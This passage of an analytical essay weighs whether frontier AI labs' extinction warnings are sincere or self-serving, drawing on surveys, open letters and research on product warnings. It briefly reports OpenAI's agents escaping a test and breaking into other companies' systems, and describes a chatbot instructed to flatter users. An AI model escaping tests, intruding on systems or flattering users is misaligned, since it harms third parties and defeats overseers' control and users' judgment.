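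*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) identifies several claims that supporters of the distraction argument need to prove. One is that talk of extinction increases investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and that rapid development then made people worry about extinction. Another claim is that extra investment would distract people from present harms, which does not necessarily follow. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract the public from those harms.

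### Testing whether one fear displaces another

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, two with 3,000 people each and one with 4,800. Half of the people in the second experiment lived in Britain, and all the other participants across the three experiments lived in the United States.

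Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcomes were, how much they would matter, or a combination of these.

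Readers of the headlines about extinction became more inclined to think AI capable of causing a catastrophe. In both studies that used a five-point scale, their ratings were about a quarter of a point higher than the control group's. But they did not become consistently less worried about immediate harms, and in the first study they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing these, by 0.18 points. People in every group were more worried about immediate harms than about extinction when they rated what AI could do and what was likely to happen.

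One result did suggest distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of comparisons. The third study, which had more participants, found no such drop, so the earlier result may well have been due to chance.

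The experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people less concerned about biased software. They are much weaker evidence about legislatures, which have to choose which bills to debate, whereas survey participants can rate every danger as serious. The participants also answered after reading five headlines, not after years of them. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks does not “automatically” reduce alertness to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise takes the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says that it leaves open the effects on research funding and regulators' attention.

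Government action in late 2023 gives a mixed picture. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. At the British government's AI summit a few days later, most of the discussions of risk were on subjects connected with catastrophe. The organisers explained that countries could handle many other harms at home or through existing international bodies.

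A later survey instead raises a problem for the barrier argument. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that those about jobs, relationships or mental health make the public more worried about AI than those about extinction. Unlike the Zurich experiments, the survey did not test whether one worry displaces another. But if its conclusion is right, a lab that wanted voters to demand strict rules would do better to talk about unemployment. The labs could still be using warnings of extinction to persuade politicians, who may react differently.

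### What each argument predicts

The laws that governments have passed so far are a poor guide to what the labs want. VandeHei and Allen point out that eleven weeks after Amodei called for oversight in September 2026, there were no new laws, and the labs had signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to police themselves. This could mean that a campaign of distraction had succeeded, but Sacks and others were resisting the laws that Amodei had asked for, so the labs may have lost the argument. The labs' requests to governments are better evidence, because the two arguments imply different requests.

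| Subject of the rule | If labs want to burden smaller rivals | If labs want to avoid rules on present harms |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | They ask for a legal requirement that covers small developers | They offer voluntary promises |
| Small developers | They oppose exemptions | They have little reason to care |
| Open-weight models | They ask for duties that open developers cannot meet | They have little reason to care |
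| Deepfakes, privacy and discrimination | They accept rules with high fixed costs | They oppose the rules or ask for delay |

A lab that sincerely feared the technology would also make some of these requests. It might well support official approval for dangerous models and oppose publishing the weights of a model that could help to make a biological weapon. Support for exempting small developers is a better test of motive. A lab that wants to burden start-ups has no reason to exempt them, whereas a lab that worries about the most powerful models can exempt them fairly safely, because a small company can rarely afford to train such a model. The test is imperfect, since safety advocates also worry about small models that users can download and strip of their safeguards, and a lab may accept an exemption only because a bill cannot pass without it.

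The distraction argument is easier to test by comparing what a lab asks for in general with what it does about a particular bill. A lab gives up nothing by supporting an international authority that may never exist. If it were using talk of catastrophe to avoid regulation, it would praise such proposals and lobby hardest against whichever bill was about to pass.

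## The view that the warnings are sincere, and the view that they are both

The leaders of frontier labs may warn about catastrophe because they think one could happen. On this view, they would have said much the same even if the warnings brought no profit.

### Fears that came before the products

Sam Altman had no AI product to sell when he wrote his posts of 2015. Galef reports that he also said that June that he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research if he were President Obama. In a 2016 New Yorker profile, which Smith quotes, Altman described preparing to survive several kinds of disaster, including an attack by AI. His supplies included guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, and he had land on the Californian coast that he could fly to. OpenAI was then a non-profit less than a year old, and it is hard to see how describing these preparations would have helped it to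 sell anything.

Old statements are good evidence of what someone thought at the time, but weaker evidence of what they think now. A person who believed something in 2015 may have stopped believing it by 2023 and kept saying it.

Many people with no stake in the labs share the fear. Smith reproduces a chart of answers from 800 published AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023. About a third of them put the chance of human extinction, or something similarly bad, at 10% or more. Some of these researchers presumably worked for AI companies, and those who were worried may have been more likely to answer.

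A statement from October 2025 avoids the first problem almost entirely. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates and the two most-cited scientists of all time, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Calling for a ban on the labs' main project does little to market it. Well-informed people can evidently reach the same fear as the executives without being paid to, which makes the executives' sincerity more plausible but doesn't show that any particular executive is sincere.

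### The executives who did not warn

By December 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology companies, but Elon Musk was the only current head of a large technology company who had said explicitly that AI might threaten human existence. If talk of extinction helped to sell AI, the heads of the other large technology companies would have had good reason to say the same.

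Most of the others were dismissive or silent. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in 2023 that he was “not at all worried” about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. When an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg of Meta in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he chose “more hysterical”. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, called the idea of an AI overlord “overhyped”. Sundar Pichai of Google and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, were exceptions. Pichai said in 2023 that humanity might lose control of the technology, and Scott signed that year's extinction statement.

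Jensen Huang's case is the hardest to explain under the advertising view. His company, Nvidia, makes most of the chips that labs use to train large models, and its value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. During that period, Huang told the New Yorker that he had never worried about AI and that it worked no differently from a microwave oven.

Zuckerberg seems to have thought that warnings were bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by rushing into AI.

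This comparison weakens the advertising view less than it first appears to. Microsoft and Amazon could profit from the labs' alarming claims without repeating them. They also had shops, phones, software and advertising businesses that a public scare might damage, and regulators were already watching them. A young company that needs billions of dollars for a single technology has more to gain by making it sound world-changing. So the executives' silence is good evidence that not every seller of AI profits from talking about extinction, but the labs may still be a special case.

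The large companies have since become somewhat less relaxed. In November 2025 Microsoft launched a "humanist superintelligence" team under Mustafa Suleyman and pledged a long-term focus on safety (Outlook Business, *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks*). By September 2026 Musk was calling for slower development alongside Altman and Dario Amodei (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). Huang had described OpenAI's new Astra model as AGI, according to the interviewer in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), so an executive can evidently praise the power of AI without warning that it might kill people.

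### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, two months before he would have owned any of his shares in the company, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said he no longer had anything to gain from “juicing up Anthropic's valuation”. Several researchers had earlier resigned from other companies over safety, but they had worked there for years and presumably kept their shares.

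Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. His post may have made him richer if alarm makes every lab look more powerful and therefore more valuable, or poorer if it frightens customers and encourages regulation. One cannot use these shares to judge his motives without first deciding whether warnings are profitable, which is the point in dispute. The shares he gave up at Anthropic are clearer evidence, because he lost them whatever the effect of his post.

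Coxon's sincerity is easier to establish than that of the people he worked for. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers “couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible” and express more fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If he is right, the labs' leaders understate their fears in public, which they would have little reason to do if the warnings were advertising. However, his account is second-hand, and he named nobody.

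Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported him in public. Newport quotes both in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Evan Hubinger is the company's head of alignment science, the study of how to make AI do what its developers intend. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks added that more senior employees were generally more worried. Both men had a stake in the company as employees, and possibly as shareholders. But Anthropic markets itself as the careful lab, and having its head of alignment science say that it lacks a plan would be a poor way to promote it.

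### The employees' letter

Six weeks before he resigned, Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of competing AI companies. It appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into other companies' systems. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that work.

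*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list, shows that 1,134 people had signed by the end of the first day, 267 of them anonymously. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The total soon passed 1,200. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, found such agreement striking in an industry full of “bitter rivalries” (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

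Some of the comments are difficult to read as publicity. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his employer was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI was “a bit conflicted” about his endorsement because he firmly opposed regulatory capture and distrusted governments with technology this powerful. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but had seen the pressure it put on labs to cut corners on safety. The anonymous signatories could not gain personal attention by signing.

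OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, though, so it was not a revolt against management. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter also did not ask any company to slow down immediately, and most employees did not sign it. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives one estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

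Nate Soares complained that the letter was too mild. He wrote that engineers who feared a bridge might destroy civilisation would look bad if they began by praising the better commutes it could bring. Mowshowitz replied that the cautious wording allowed people with different views of the danger to sign. The letter does not mention extinction, which is a strange omission if its purpose was to make AI sound frighteningly powerful.

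Employees of AI companies often hold shares, which could make their warnings less or more believable. If alarm raises a lab's value, the signatories stood to gain from the letter, but if the slowdown they asked for would lower it, they stood to lose. Either way, one signature hardly changes the signer's wealth. Suppose an employee owns $2 million of shares, a slowdown would cut their value by a fifth, and the whole letter made a slowdown one percentage point more likely. The letter then costs the employee $4,000 on average, and the employee's own signature, one of about 1,200, accounts for roughly $3 of that. Shares are a stronger influence on the executives who decide whether a lab slows down.

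### Sam Altman's changing statements

Altman is the hardest case for the view that the warnings are simply sincere. In November 2023, less than six months after signing the extinction statement, he told an interviewer that he did not think “we're all going to go extinct” and that “it's going to be great”. His September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* did not mention extinction and specified only one drawback, disruption to jobs. In 2025 he published *The Gentle Singularity*, whose title alone was meant to reassure, according to *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*. That October, he was more worried about AI changing people's minds by accident than about a deliberate takeover, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).

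OpenAI's warnings returned in November 2025, when it described the risks of superintelligence as "potentially catastrophic", Outlook Business reported. In 2026 Altman and his chief scientist wrote that automating everything would be dangerous, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. By September, Altman was saying that OpenAI should not train or release a model unless it could make a convincing case that the model was safe. On 30 November he called for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, hours after Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, sarcastically implied that Altman himself could do something about the pace of AI progress.

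Critics can explain all of this as opportunism, but that explanation would fit almost any record. They can say that alarm helped OpenAI attract money and talented researchers when it was a small non-profit, and that reassurance suited it once it was a large company that wanted customers and feared regulation. On this account, alarm became useful again when OpenAI was preparing to sell shares and competing with Anthropic, which had a better reputation for safety. But if Altman had warned continuously for eleven years, the same critics could have called all of it advertising.

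A kinder explanation is that Altman changed his mind as the evidence changed. ChatGPT mostly did what people asked, which may have reassured him. He later told Fortune that the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was the company's biggest wake-up call. He also said that OpenAI had paused training because of it. But his sharper warnings began months before the escape. The softening of his earlier warnings is even harder to explain this way, because in 2015 he feared machines more intelligent than people, and such machines were getting closer between 2023 and 2025.

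Altman's estimate of the danger may explain part of the inconsistency. He once put the risk of extinction at about 2%, Smith reports, and later called it “big enough to take seriously”. Someone who believes that can honestly say both that humanity will probably be fine and that the danger should be a global priority. Altman could then suit his audience without lying, by choosing which point to emphasise. This suggests that his emphasis is poor evidence of his beliefs, and that commercial convenience probably influenced it. The 2% estimate does not explain his 2015 remark that AI would “probably” end the world, unless he was exaggerating or has since become more optimistic.

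### Newport's dilemma

In his essay on "doom trolling", Newport argued that the labs either believe their warnings and must stop, or do not believe them and are frightening people for money.

The usual reply is that a rival would build the same thing anyway. Smith thinks the labs carry on mainly because their employees expect Musk or the Chinese Communist Party to build superintelligence if the labs stop, and would rather build it themselves. Smith also mentions a less noble motive, the hope of a longer life. Amodei has written that AI could double the human lifespan to 150 years and perhaps let people live as long as they like, and someone who will otherwise certainly die might accept a considerable risk for that. Smith doubts that this motive matters as much as the concern about rivals.

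Axios compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both slowed down. The comparison works well for market share but less well for extinction, because a lab would gain nothing from its lead if it destroyed the world. A lab that feared extinction should race only if it thought stopping alone would barely reduce the danger.

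A lab that justifies building a dangerous technology by saying a rival would build it anyway must also believe that its own presence makes the race safer. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe without a careful lab is 10%. The careful lab's safety research lowers this by two percentage points, but its competition adds three by making the other labs hurry. The lab has then raised the chance of catastrophe to 11%, even though a rival would have built the technology anyway. If every lab believes that it is the careful one, some of them must be wrong.

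So the reply is a better defence against the charge of lying than against the charge of recklessness, because people may sincerely expect a worse competitor to take their place if they stop and still be wrong to continue.

Newport has since moved away from the idea that the labs are lying. After Coxon's resignation he guessed that they were driven by an ideology of technological salvation, and wrote that they were “acting outside market interest”. He also proposed a narrower step than a complete stop, which is to abandon AI agents that have hacking tools, few safety checks and permission to run unsupervised for days. Ordinary agents, which repeatedly ask a model what to do next and then do it, do not worry him much. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could abandon the more dangerous kind with essentially no effect on revenue. That may be optimistic, since much of an agent's value to buyers is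 that it can work for a long time unsupervised. But if he is even partly right, the labs could reduce the danger and still compete, which makes the threat from rivals a weaker excuse.

Biologists faced a similar choice in the 1970s. In 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the results might be hazardous. In February 1975 researchers met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the 1974 request, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and the field later made a great deal of money. The request came two years before Genentech was founded, so it seems unlikely that it was meant to promote the company.

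The biologists came closer than the labs to meeting Newport's standard, because they held back first and agreed on the rules afterwards. Smith says he can find only one real example of leading researchers slowing a technology by refusing to push it forward, a pause in bird flu research in the early 2010s, but Asilomar seems to be another. Holding back was also much easier for the biologists than it would be for the labs, because the field was small, most of its members worked in universities, and no company stood to lose billions of dollars if the experiments were delayed.

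### Three ways of mixing belief and profit

Michael Serazio's remark that a warning can be both alarm and advertising leaves open how the two combine. One possibility is that executives sincerely believe in the danger but choose when to talk about it, so profit affects the timing and volume of their warnings but not their belief. Altman's record fits this reasonably well, as does Coxon's claim that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Executives can just as easily choose to stay silent, so counting only the warnings would miss part of the strategy. The best test would compare executives' public statements with their private messages over several years. If the private messages stay steady while the public statements rise and fall with the company's needs, strategic timing is the likely explanation.

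Another possibility is selection, which doesn't require anyone to be strategic. Imagine 100 people who want to start AI companies. Twenty believe that AI will transform the world or destroy it, and the other 80 consider it a useful kind of software. Investors looking for enormous returns fund half of the first group and one in twenty of the second. That gives ten believers and four others, so believers make up 71% of the funded founders, compared with 20% of the applicants. Every founder has been honest, but the investors have filled the industry with people whose beliefs make AI sound immensely powerful.

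Selection would also explain why the heads of older technology companies were so much calmer, since their boards and investors had chosen them to sell software, phones or groceries. It may also help explain why a larger share of employees signed the July letter at Anthropic, which attracts people who worry about AI, than at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, although having a chief executive who signed must have helped. This does not prove that investors preferred believers, and a founder's early success or technical skill may have mattered far more to them. But if selection is at work, the sincerity of the labs' leaders is little evidence that they are right, because investors would have found sincere believers to fund even if the danger were imaginary.

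Profit may also shape the belief itself, through what psychologists call motivated reasoning. People examine an unwelcome conclusion more critically than a convenient one, usually without noticing. In its simplest form, this is a poor explanation for the warnings. People who make a dangerous product would normally prefer to think it harmless, as cigarette makers long insisted theirs was, so motivated reasoning explains Huang's confidence better than Hubinger's fear.

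It is more convincing as an explanation of why people who fear AI keep building it. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that there was sometimes perhaps "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead. An employee who exaggerates how bad rivals are can keep working on AI while still fearing it. The most convenient belief for the leader of a frontier lab is that AI is extremely dangerous and that the world will be safer if their lab builds it. The scientists who called for a ban in October 2025 had no such job to protect, and they agreed about the danger but did not accept that anyone should build it yet.

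## What a danger warning usually does to sales and share prices

A warning, sincere or not, makes money only if people who hear it buy more, pay more for the shares or help the firm in some other way. Researchers have measured how customers and investors respond to news of danger from cigarettes, medicines, video games, chatbots and factories. Most of the warnings they studied came from a regulator or an experimenter rather than a chief executive, but the results still give a rough idea of how people usually react when they learn that a product may hurt them.

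### Why the famous cases mislead

Some firms in tobacco, medicines and chemicals have made money from talk of danger. People remember these cases because the outcome is so unusual, so the cases are a poor guide to how often warnings make money. Suppose that 200 companies warn about their own products. Ten of them, or one in twenty, gain sales, and the other 190 lose sales or notice no difference. A historian could write an accurate book about how the ten profited and still leave readers thinking that warnings usually raise sales.

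Social scientists call this mistake selecting on the outcome. The ten cases can show that a warning can be profitable, and how, but to learn how often, researchers have to start with the warnings and then find out what followed. Experimenters do this by randomly assigning who sees a warning. Economists who study share prices do it by collecting every event of a certain kind, such as all the recalls in an industry, whether or not the company gained.

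Published experiments can have a milder version of the same problem. A finding that a warning attracted people makes a more interesting paper than a finding that it put them off, so the number of published studies in which warnings backfired is weak evidence of how often they do.

### Admitted faults and delayed sales

People expect advertisers to hide a product's drawbacks, so an advertiser who admits one may seem more honest. In 2006 the marketing researcher Martin Eisend combined the results of earlier experiments on such "two-sided" advertisements and found that they tended to be more credible than advertisements containing only praise. But the typical two-sided advertisement praises the qualities that buyers care about most and admits a fault in something less important, such as a restaurant's uncomfortable chairs. A company is unlikely to gain in the same way by admitting that its product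 is dangerous.

Warnings about medicines and cigarettes disclose much worse faults. *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time* (Steinhart, Carmon and Trope, 2013) argued that even these can help a seller if enough time passes. Its explanation is that people think about distant events in general terms and near ones in detail. Someone who will use a product tomorrow thinks about the side effects, while someone who will use it in three months is more influenced by a general sense that the advertisement was honest.

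In the first experiment, 71 smokers in Israel saw an advertisement for an unfamiliar brand of cigarettes, with or without a warning about the risks of smoking. They could then order packs at $2 each. Half the smokers expected delivery within 24 hours and the other half in three months. A second experiment offered 74 women an artificial sweetener, straight after they saw an advertisement for it or two weeks later. The table gives the average number of packs or packages each person chose to buy.

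| Product and timing | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes, delivered within 24 hours | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| Cigarettes, delivered in three months | 0.87 | 5.16 |
| Sweetener, offered at once | 5.50 | 0.33 |
| Sweetener, offered two weeks later | 0.80 | 2.92 |

Both warnings cut immediate purchases sharply and raised later ones, so whether a seller gained would depend on when customers buy. The sweetener warning reduced purchases by about 5.2 packages for each person who could buy at once and increased them by about 2.1 for each person who had to wait. At those rates, the seller would sell more overall only if more than about 71% of customers bought after the delay. For the cigarettes, the threshold is about 34%.

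These percentages are only illustrative, because the groups averaged fewer than twenty people and the orders varied widely. Among smokers who saw the warning and expected to wait three months, the standard deviation was 7.38 packs, more than the average order, so a few large orders may account for much of the difference. The experimenters apologised and cancelled the sales, so nobody received the cigarettes or the sweetener.

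Two further experiments measured opinions instead of purchases. Men who had just seen an advertisement for a hair-loss medicine rated the medicine 3.17 out of 7 if the advertisement warned of weight gain, and 4.29 if it did not. Two weeks later the order had reversed, and the ratings were 4.94 with the warning and 3.35 without it. The warning made no difference at first to how much the men trusted the advertisement, but after two weeks those who had seen the warning trusted the advertisement more.

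The other experiment, on a medicine for erectile dysfunction, is less useful here because all 34 men saw the warning, so it cannot show that the warning made the medicine more attractive. Men who expected the medicine to go on sale the following year did find it more attractive than those who expected it soon, which supports the idea that side effects worry people less when a product is further from going on sale.

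The delay that these effects need is easy to find in the AI industry, where a company may sign a contract for an AI model months after its managers heard a speech about the dangers. The other conditions are harder to meet. Steinhart and colleagues tested warnings about side effects, which appeared inside an advertisement that promised a benefit and which people could push into the background. A warning that AI may kill everyone is difficult to treat as a side effect. The researchers also tried to test whether it matters that a firm warns voluntarily, but their pilot studies failed because most participants did not believe that the warning was voluntary. The experiments therefore do not cover voluntary warnings, which are the kind that frontier labs mostly give. The participants' disbelief also suggests that a firm may get little credit for warning voluntarily.

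### How a longer list can sound safer

A firm can also make a danger seem smaller by mentioning other dangers alongside it. The US Food and Drug Administration requires television advertisements for medicines to mention side effects, and the lists often include both serious ones, such as strokes and suicidal thoughts, and minor ones, such as a dry mouth. *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) reports six experiments on the effect of such lists, with 3,059 people in the United States.

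In the first, 804 people listened to a real advertisement for Cymbalta, a medicine for depression. Half heard all 78 seconds, and the others heard a version three seconds shorter, which left out nausea, dry mouth and constipation. People who heard the full list rated the side effects slightly less severe, at 5.43 out of 7 compared with 5.62. Experiments with printed information about three other medicines, for insomnia, depression and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, gave similar results.

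The likely reason is that people average the dangers instead of adding them up. If a listener scores two serious side effects at 9 out of 10 each, the average is 9. Adding a headache scored at 1 lowers the average to 6.3, although a medicine that causes all three is worse than one that causes only the first two. Inattention does not seem to explain the result, because people who heard the full Cymbalta advertisement remembered more of the serious side effects than those who heard the shorter one.

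Across the experiments, people who learned only of the serious side effects rated severity 0.285 standard deviations higher than people who received the full list. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 61% of the first group gave a higher severity rating than the average person in the second. This effect is modest, and the effect on demand was even weaker. In three of the experiments, the full list did not directly make the medicine more attractive. Sivanathan and Kakkar found only an indirect link, in which the full list lowered perceived severity and people who perceived less severity liked the medicine more.

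The effect also disappeared when the experimenters printed the serious side effects in large red type and the minor ones in black, so it requires a list that gives a headache and liver failure roughly equal prominence. More importantly, everyone in these experiments learned about serious side effects, so the results do not show that a company with a warning sells more than one without. They show that a long warning can be less frightening than a short one, which is useful to a company that has to warn anyway.

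Something similar might happen to readers of a securities filing. Anthropic's prospectus included catastrophe among 93 pages of risk factors. A reader who averages extinction with ordinary business risks may be less alarmed than one who reads only about extinction. If so, the filing would reassure investors by making AI sound less dangerous, which is the opposite of the advertising view.

### Forbidden video games

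Several experiments suggest that age labels meant to keep children away from violent games attract them instead. In 2009 Marije Nije Bijvank and colleagues in Amsterdam asked 310 Dutch children aged 7 to 17 to rate fictitious games. According to HealthDay, children of all ages were more eager to play the games with restrictive age labels. They also preferred games with violence labels, especially the boys. The violence labels appealed more to children who tend to resist rules, according to Fox News' *study kids drawn to restricted video games*.

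Psychologists call this the forbidden-fruit effect. People may want a forbidden thing more because they resent the threat to their freedom and want to restore it. Or they may value things more when they are hard to get. A simpler possibility is that children who like violent games use violence labels to find them.

The children in Amsterdam had little information besides the labels, because each game came with only a paragraph of description. Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof (2012), in *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents*, repeated the test with the real covers of little-known games and DVDs, with the labels in their normal size and position. They showed these to 657 Dutch pupils aged 9 to 11 or 13 to 15 and found no forbidden-fruit effect. Pupils who were too young for a product according to its label gave it an average of 6.01 out of 10, compared with 6.02 from pupils who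 were old enough and 6.00 from pupils who saw no age label.

Symbols warning of violence, sex and bad language made the products less attractive to younger pupils, who rated them 6.12 on average with the symbols and 6.45 without. The symbols made no difference to older pupils. Even the 270 pupils who scored highest on rebelliousness and thrill-seeking showed no preference for the labelled products.

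Gosselt and colleagues suspect that many earlier experiments found an effect because they described the product only briefly and made the warning very conspicuous. In one, the warning was printed in capital letters between asterisks. In another, students were told that a record was the only one Britain had declared legally obscene. An earlier experiment with real album covers also found that the usual "explicit lyrics" label made records less appealing.

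A smaller study, *Forbidden or Promising Fruit?* (Decock and Van Looy, 2011), complicates this explanation. It used convincing covers for invented games and still found that labels attracted participants under 18. The study's 41 participants repeatedly chose between two covers, so each version of a cover appeared about twenty times. The younger participants chose a cover about 1.4 more times, on average, when it had a label. This procedure may have drawn attention to the labels, because participants saw the same six covers repeatedly with only the labels changing.

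The adults in that study did not prefer games with either age or violence labels. An 18+ label doesn't forbid an adult anything, but a violence label still tells an adult what the game contains. The forbidden-fruit effect is therefore unlikely to explain why businesses buy AI. It might apply better to a model that a lab withholds, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, because the public cannot have it. But AI buyers are mostly adults who can look at benchmark scores, and the effect was strongest in children who knew almost nothing else about the product.

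### Airlines and a flattering chatbot

Airlines kept mountains and night flying out of their advertisements and moved the subject of safety into the legally required preflight briefings. Gioino notes that they then spent years turning these briefings into short films and songs.

Any airline could have broken with this custom and tried to win nervous passengers by talking about crashes and its superior maintenance. Airlines compete hard for passengers, so their reluctance to do this suggests that they expected it to lose them business. They may have been wrong, since an industry can keep a custom for decades because nobody dares to test it. Pan Am's campaign about security was a rare exception, but it is poor evidence because the bombing of Flight 103 would have damaged the airline whatever its advertisements had said.

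*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence about AI. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified, whatever it was. Some people saw no label, and others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The shortest stated that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the longest also mentioned harm to people's relationships and well-being.

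The plain statement that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Both longer banners reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their desire to use it again. That desire fell by 0.15 standard deviations with the less alarming banner and by 0.11 with the more alarming one. These changes are small. Before the experiment, the researchers had chosen 0.15 as the smallest effect that would interest them, and several results fell below it.

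The warnings did not reliably change the chatbot's effect on users. Those who saw a warning were about as convinced as the others that they had been in the right, and about as unwilling to apologise or make amends. The warnings therefore slightly damaged the product's reputation without reliably protecting its users.

However, the chatbot's fault was flattery, a weakness that would not make anyone admire it more. A warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking might affect trust differently, particularly among customers who want hacking skills. Ibrahim and colleagues also questioned people right after the conversation, when, judging by the experiments on cigarettes and sweeteners, a warning is likely to do the most harm.

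### What share prices can show

An event study measures how far a company's share price departs from its expected path after a piece of news. Suppose a toy company's shares usually move 1.2% for every 1% that the stock market moves. On a day when the market rises 1%, the company announces that its most popular toy can catch fire. The shares should have risen about 1.2%, but they fall 1.8%. The difference of 3 percentage points is the abnormal return. If the company was worth $2 billion the evening before, the announcement seems to have cost its shareholders about $60 million.

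One company's abnormal return may be due to chance. If the toy company's daily return typically differs from its expected return by 1.5 percentage points, a gap of 3 points or more will occur by chance about one day in twenty. Economists therefore average over many companies or announcements. With 100 unrelated announcements, the typical error in the average shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.15, and chance would be very unlikely to produce an average fall of 3 points.

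The method works only if the news surprises investors, because the share price already reflects anything they expected. It also works badly when a company announces two things at once, as AI labs do when they publish a warning together with test scores.

In a 1985 event study of American drug and car recalls, Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman found that shareholders lost considerably more than the direct costs of a recall, such as repairing cars or destroying pills. The rest presumably reflected lost reputation and the prospect of lawsuits. Competitors' shares also tended to fall, so investors seem to have expected the bad news to hurt the whole industry more than it helped rivals win customers. But when George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly re-examined the car recalls in 1988, they found little evidence of significant losses, so the evidence is stronger for drugs than for cars.

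A recall reveals a defect in something that customers have already bought. James Hamilton (1995) studied a disclosure that was closer to a warning, although it was compulsory. A US law of 1986 made factories report the toxic chemicals they released, and the government published the first figures in June 1989. Hamilton found that the companies' shares did worse than expected on the day of publication, with an average loss of $4.1 million in value per company, a small sum for a large manufacturer. The people at risk were mostly neighbours of the factories, not customers, so investors may have been worrying about regulation and cleanup costs.

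Economists have also used event studies on news about cigarettes, where the effects of danger and regulation are harder to separate. Little share-price data has been available for the frontier labs, because Anthropic had no publicly traded shares until November 2026. The older results are also hard to apply to AI, because a warning about a very capable model may contain good news about its abilities, whereas leaking chemicals and faulty brakes are only bad news. The studies of recalls and pollution give a reason to expect losses from the news of danger, but they don't show whether the news of the model's abilities would outweigh those losses.

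### What the largest companies choose to say

Managers know more about their own customers and investors than any experimenter does, so their behaviour is another clue to whether warnings are profitable. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied the world's 100 most valuable listed companies and another 100 chosen at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They searched 539 annual reports and other public documents for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks, ranging from discrimination to AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. A language model classified the passages and people checked the results.

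Of the top 100 companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. The researchers estimate that 62% of the top 1,000 acknowledged none, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. In that estimate, each of the 100 smaller companies in the sample counts nine times, because it represents nine companies ranked 101 to 1,000. The estimate implies that roughly 65 of those 100 smaller companies acknowledged none.

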